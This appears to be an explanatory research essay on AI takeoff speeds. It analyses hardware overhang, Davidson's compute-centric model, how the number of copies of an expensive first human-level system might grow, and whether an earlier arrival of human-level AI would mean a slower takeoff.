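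Davidson measures takeoff from a point before human-level AI exists. He estimates that AI able to automate 20% of mental work could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. An expensive human-level system might therefore arrive while cheaper, weaker AI is already changing many jobs, and officials would have to deal with both at once.

### When the chips are ready before the software

In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg described what could happen if software were the last obstacle to human-level AI. Chips would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the right methods, so whoever found them could immediately run a huge number of copies of the AI. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang in his book. AI Impacts, a research group, defines the term similarly, and the forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses its definition.

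The post illustrates the idea with Meta's language model Llama 3. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 24,000 chips. One chip can produce about 2,000 tokens a second, so if each copy needs 40, the whole cluster can run 1.2 million copies. According to the post, the ratios should be similar for a human-level system, and so many copies working together would probably amount to a superintelligence.

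Several readers doubted the last step. One said that identical copies might share the same blind spots. Another observed that large groups of existing models are not much more intelligent than one model. This reader expected AI organisations to resemble human ones, which get more done than an individual without being much smarter. But a developer can improve one copy and send the update to all the others, which no human organisation can do with its staff. The copies could probably transform the economy even if they never became a single superior mind.

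The writer also suggests reducing the overhang by combining many weaker models to reach human level sooner. Each human-level copy would then need more hardware. If it took 1,000 Llama-sized models to do one person's work, Meta's cluster could run only 1,200 human-level copies. This is the opposite of an overhang, because computing power would be the limit when AI first reached human level.

But if the developer later trained one model to do the work of the 1,000, the same cluster could run 1.2 million copies of it without new chips. An expensive first system therefore delays the effects of an overhang without removing the overhang, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the software improves.

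### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson estimates how much harder it is to build AI that can do all mental work than AI that can do a fifth of it, and then how fast developers could close the gap. He measures both in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips perform twice as many operations per dollar, and the developer spends three times as much on the largest training run, effective compute rises twelvefold.

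His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. In a simple version of the model, human investment roughly triples effective compute each year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years.

The full model adds AI's contribution. If AI automates half the tasks in chip design, engineers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles their output. Plentiful AI labour on the automated half raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain to about eightfold. With effects like these included, takeoff lasts about five years on Davidson's best guesses. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

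Running costs hardly matter in these results. Davidson assumed that training a human-level system would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. A developer with enough computing power for that training could run about ten trillion copies of the system. He also noted that renting enough chips to match a standard estimate of the human brain's computing power cost only about $10 an hour.

In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson wrote that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, a possibility that Ord later raised. In that case, Davidson wrote, it would be more useful to track when automation became profitable than when it became possible.

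Davidson's framework shows how a first system could be so expensive. A developer can make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power when the model runs. In one of Davidson's examples, a training run is 100 times too small for human-level AI. The developer has enough compute to run 100 billion copies of a human-level model, but uses it to get the work of one billion such copies from the weaker model. Davidson estimated that allowing this tradeoff would bring full automation forward by about five years.

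In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer criticised Davidson for leaving the exchange of runtime compute for training compute off by default in the model, since the results were very sensitive to it. The reviewer concluded that the exchange works over at most about three orders of magnitude. The reviewer was right to want it included, because reasoning models have since made this exchange and Ord's argument depends on it.

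A developer that used enough extra computing per copy to reach human level sooner would have no spare computing left and could run only a few copies. Takeoff would last longer because it would start earlier, while wide use would come no later than it otherwise would.

The expensive stage is also more likely if human-level AI needs much less training compute than Davidson assumed. He noted that if training took less than 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms, developers might not be able to run enough copies to speed up research significantly. His figure of ten trillion copies assumes a training run 100 million times larger.

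### From a thousand copies to a million

A slow start can lead to very fast growth. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 copies of its first human-level system. Each year, better software lets the same chips run five times as many copies, and the developer doubles its chips. The number of copies then rises tenfold a year.

| Time since the first system | If it starts with 1,000 copies | If it starts with a million copies |
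|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 years | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 3 years | 1 million | 1 billion |

The expensive system reaches a million copies three years after it first runs. After that, its copies multiply exactly as fast as those of the system that started with a million. The high initial cost therefore only adds three years at the beginning.

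The number of copies would double every 3.6 months, so nine-tenths of the million would appear in the third year. A government that checked after 18 months would find about 32,000 copies, fewer than the number of employees at many large companies. It might reasonably decide that it had plenty of time, even though there would be a million copies 18 months later.

Growth could also speed up as the system became cheaper. Epoch AI points out that extra chips help an AI developer twice, because it can use them to run more copies and to train a more efficient model. In its formula, output is proportional to:

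*I* × *T*^*c*

*I* is the compute used to run the model, and *T* is the compute used to train it. The exponent *c* measures how much compute a developer can save when running the model by training it more. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* is 1, a developer that doubles its chips, and so doubles both *I* and *T*, gets four times the output.

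The institute applies this to an imaginary economy in which AI makes computer chips and all the new chips go back into AI. When *c* is 1, the growth rate of the chip stock doubles each time the stock doubles. Real growth would be slower, because the model assumes that chips never wear out and that twice as many AI workers always produce twice as much. The early period would still give little warning of this acceleration, because AI that cost more than human engineers would add little to chip production, while AI that cost much less could add a great deal.

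Delays in deploying improvements would limit the acceleration. Davidson's reviewer noted that growth can't keep speeding up without limit if every advance takes some minimum time to deploy. If a developer needed a month to test each new version, it could release at most 12 a year, however quickly its AI produced new ideas.

The developer might instead put its first copies to work on AI research. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after human-level AI, mainly because AI would increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold. A thousand copies would add only about a tenth to the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies, and if the number of copies grew tenfold a year, total labour would take almost two years to rise tenfold. The copies would also need chips that the company could use for experiments. Inference Magazine argues that experiments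 already limit research, so a developer should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. Better ideas could shorten the delay. For example, if software efficiency rose fivefold every six months after the first year, the developer would reach a million copies after 26 months instead of 36. It is uncertain how much AI speeds up research today, because it is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from AI.

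### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Christiano argued in a 2018 post that takeoff would probably be gradual, because a slightly worse AI would come before any extremely powerful one. An expensive first system fits this pattern, since a developer that can run a human-level system for $10 an hour could probably have run a less efficient one earlier for $1,000 an hour. By the time the cheap version arrived, people would have seen what such a system can do, and the work it is most valuable for would already have changed.

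The growth example could still fail Christiano's test of a slow takeoff, even though researchers would have years to study the system. Suppose three billion people work, each copy adds as much output as one person, and nothing else changes. Starting from 1,000 copies, it takes about five and a half years to reach 375 million, and world output has then risen by only 12.5%. A year later there are 3.75 billion copies, and output has doubled within that year.

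That result could change if weaker AI had already raised output a good deal, as Christiano expected, or if shortages of buildings, machines and other physical goods held output back. In Davidson's model, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only about four- to sixfold until there was more equipment or better technology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, expects a much more abrupt change, in which AI could become overwhelmingly powerful before weaker systems have transformed the economy. People who expect a sudden takeoff often compare humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. They argue that a modest improvement in AI might have an equally large effect.

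Davidson's reviewer suggested a possible reply. Larger primate brains share a basic design, so they could improve across most tasks at once, but AI is built differently and so can become useful in many fields while remaining poor at others. AI's abilities have been uneven so far, which supports this reply. However, the reviewer acknowledged that great strength in some fields might make up for weakness in the rest.

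A sudden breakthrough could also end the expensive stage. If a new method cut the computing each copy needed by a factor of 10,000, a developer with 1,000 copies could run ten million on the same chips. At a rate of fivefold a year, software improvements would take almost six years to achieve the same reduction. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance that AI would make more than ten years' progress at once somewhere near human level.

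He also argued that Christiano's gradual path could be very fast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even without a sudden jump, and a 60% chance that it would last less than five. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast but gradual takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, which is terrifying even though the slope is continuous.

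For an expensive first system, Davidson's view seems the most plausible of the three. The price of a given AI ability has usually fallen over months and years rather than overnight, which favours a gradual takeoff, though not a slow one, since prices fall tenfold a year.

### Whether earlier means slower

In early 2023, OpenAI gave the hardware overhang as a reason to prefer that human-level AI come soon. If it came soon, less spare computing power would have built up, so takeoff would probably be slower and people would have more time to adapt.

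The earlier estimates of the number of copies show how much this could matter. Suppose the first human-level system needs 10,000 times as many tokens per task as GPT-5, and the number of copies then grows tenfold a year.

| Chips when the system arrives, in H100 equivalents | Copies at first | Time to reach a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 (OpenAI's inference chips, 2025) | 700 | 3 years 2 months |
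| 20 million (low projection, 2030) | 29,000 | 18 months |
| 100 million (middle projection, 2030) | 150,000 | 10 months |

On these figures, the time to reach a million copies would shrink by more than half if the system arrived in 2030 instead of 2025. This supports OpenAI's argument. But researchers would also have had five more years to prepare with weaker systems, and better algorithms might reduce the number of tokens the 2030 system needed.

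The build-up of chips since 2023 has weakened the argument. By Davidson's and Epoch AI's estimates, the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 performed about 40 times as many operations per second as those used to train GPT-4. AI companies bought many of these chips to develop advanced AI sooner, so a company that speeds up development to avoid an overhang can help create one.

A high running cost would still give some protection, because it would be hard to justify moving those chips from profitable products to a system that lost money on ordinary work.

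Davidson's model also gives a reason an early arrival might mean a faster takeoff. If human-level AI is easy to build, it will probably arrive while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. A developer could then scale up quickly by taking a larger share, without waiting for new factories. When Davidson cut the typical training requirement from about 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

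If the difficulty of building human-level AI stays the same, Davidson's model links an earlier date with a slower takeoff. OpenAI made the same link, but for a different reason. In Davidson's model, a slower takeoff means that weaker AI becomes useful sooner and has more time to speed up research. He found that shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

OpenAI's argument is therefore a weak reason to hurry. Governments could reduce the overhang more directly by limiting how fast developers accumulate chips. That would also leave more time for safety research before the first system arrived, though it would delay any benefits from those chips.
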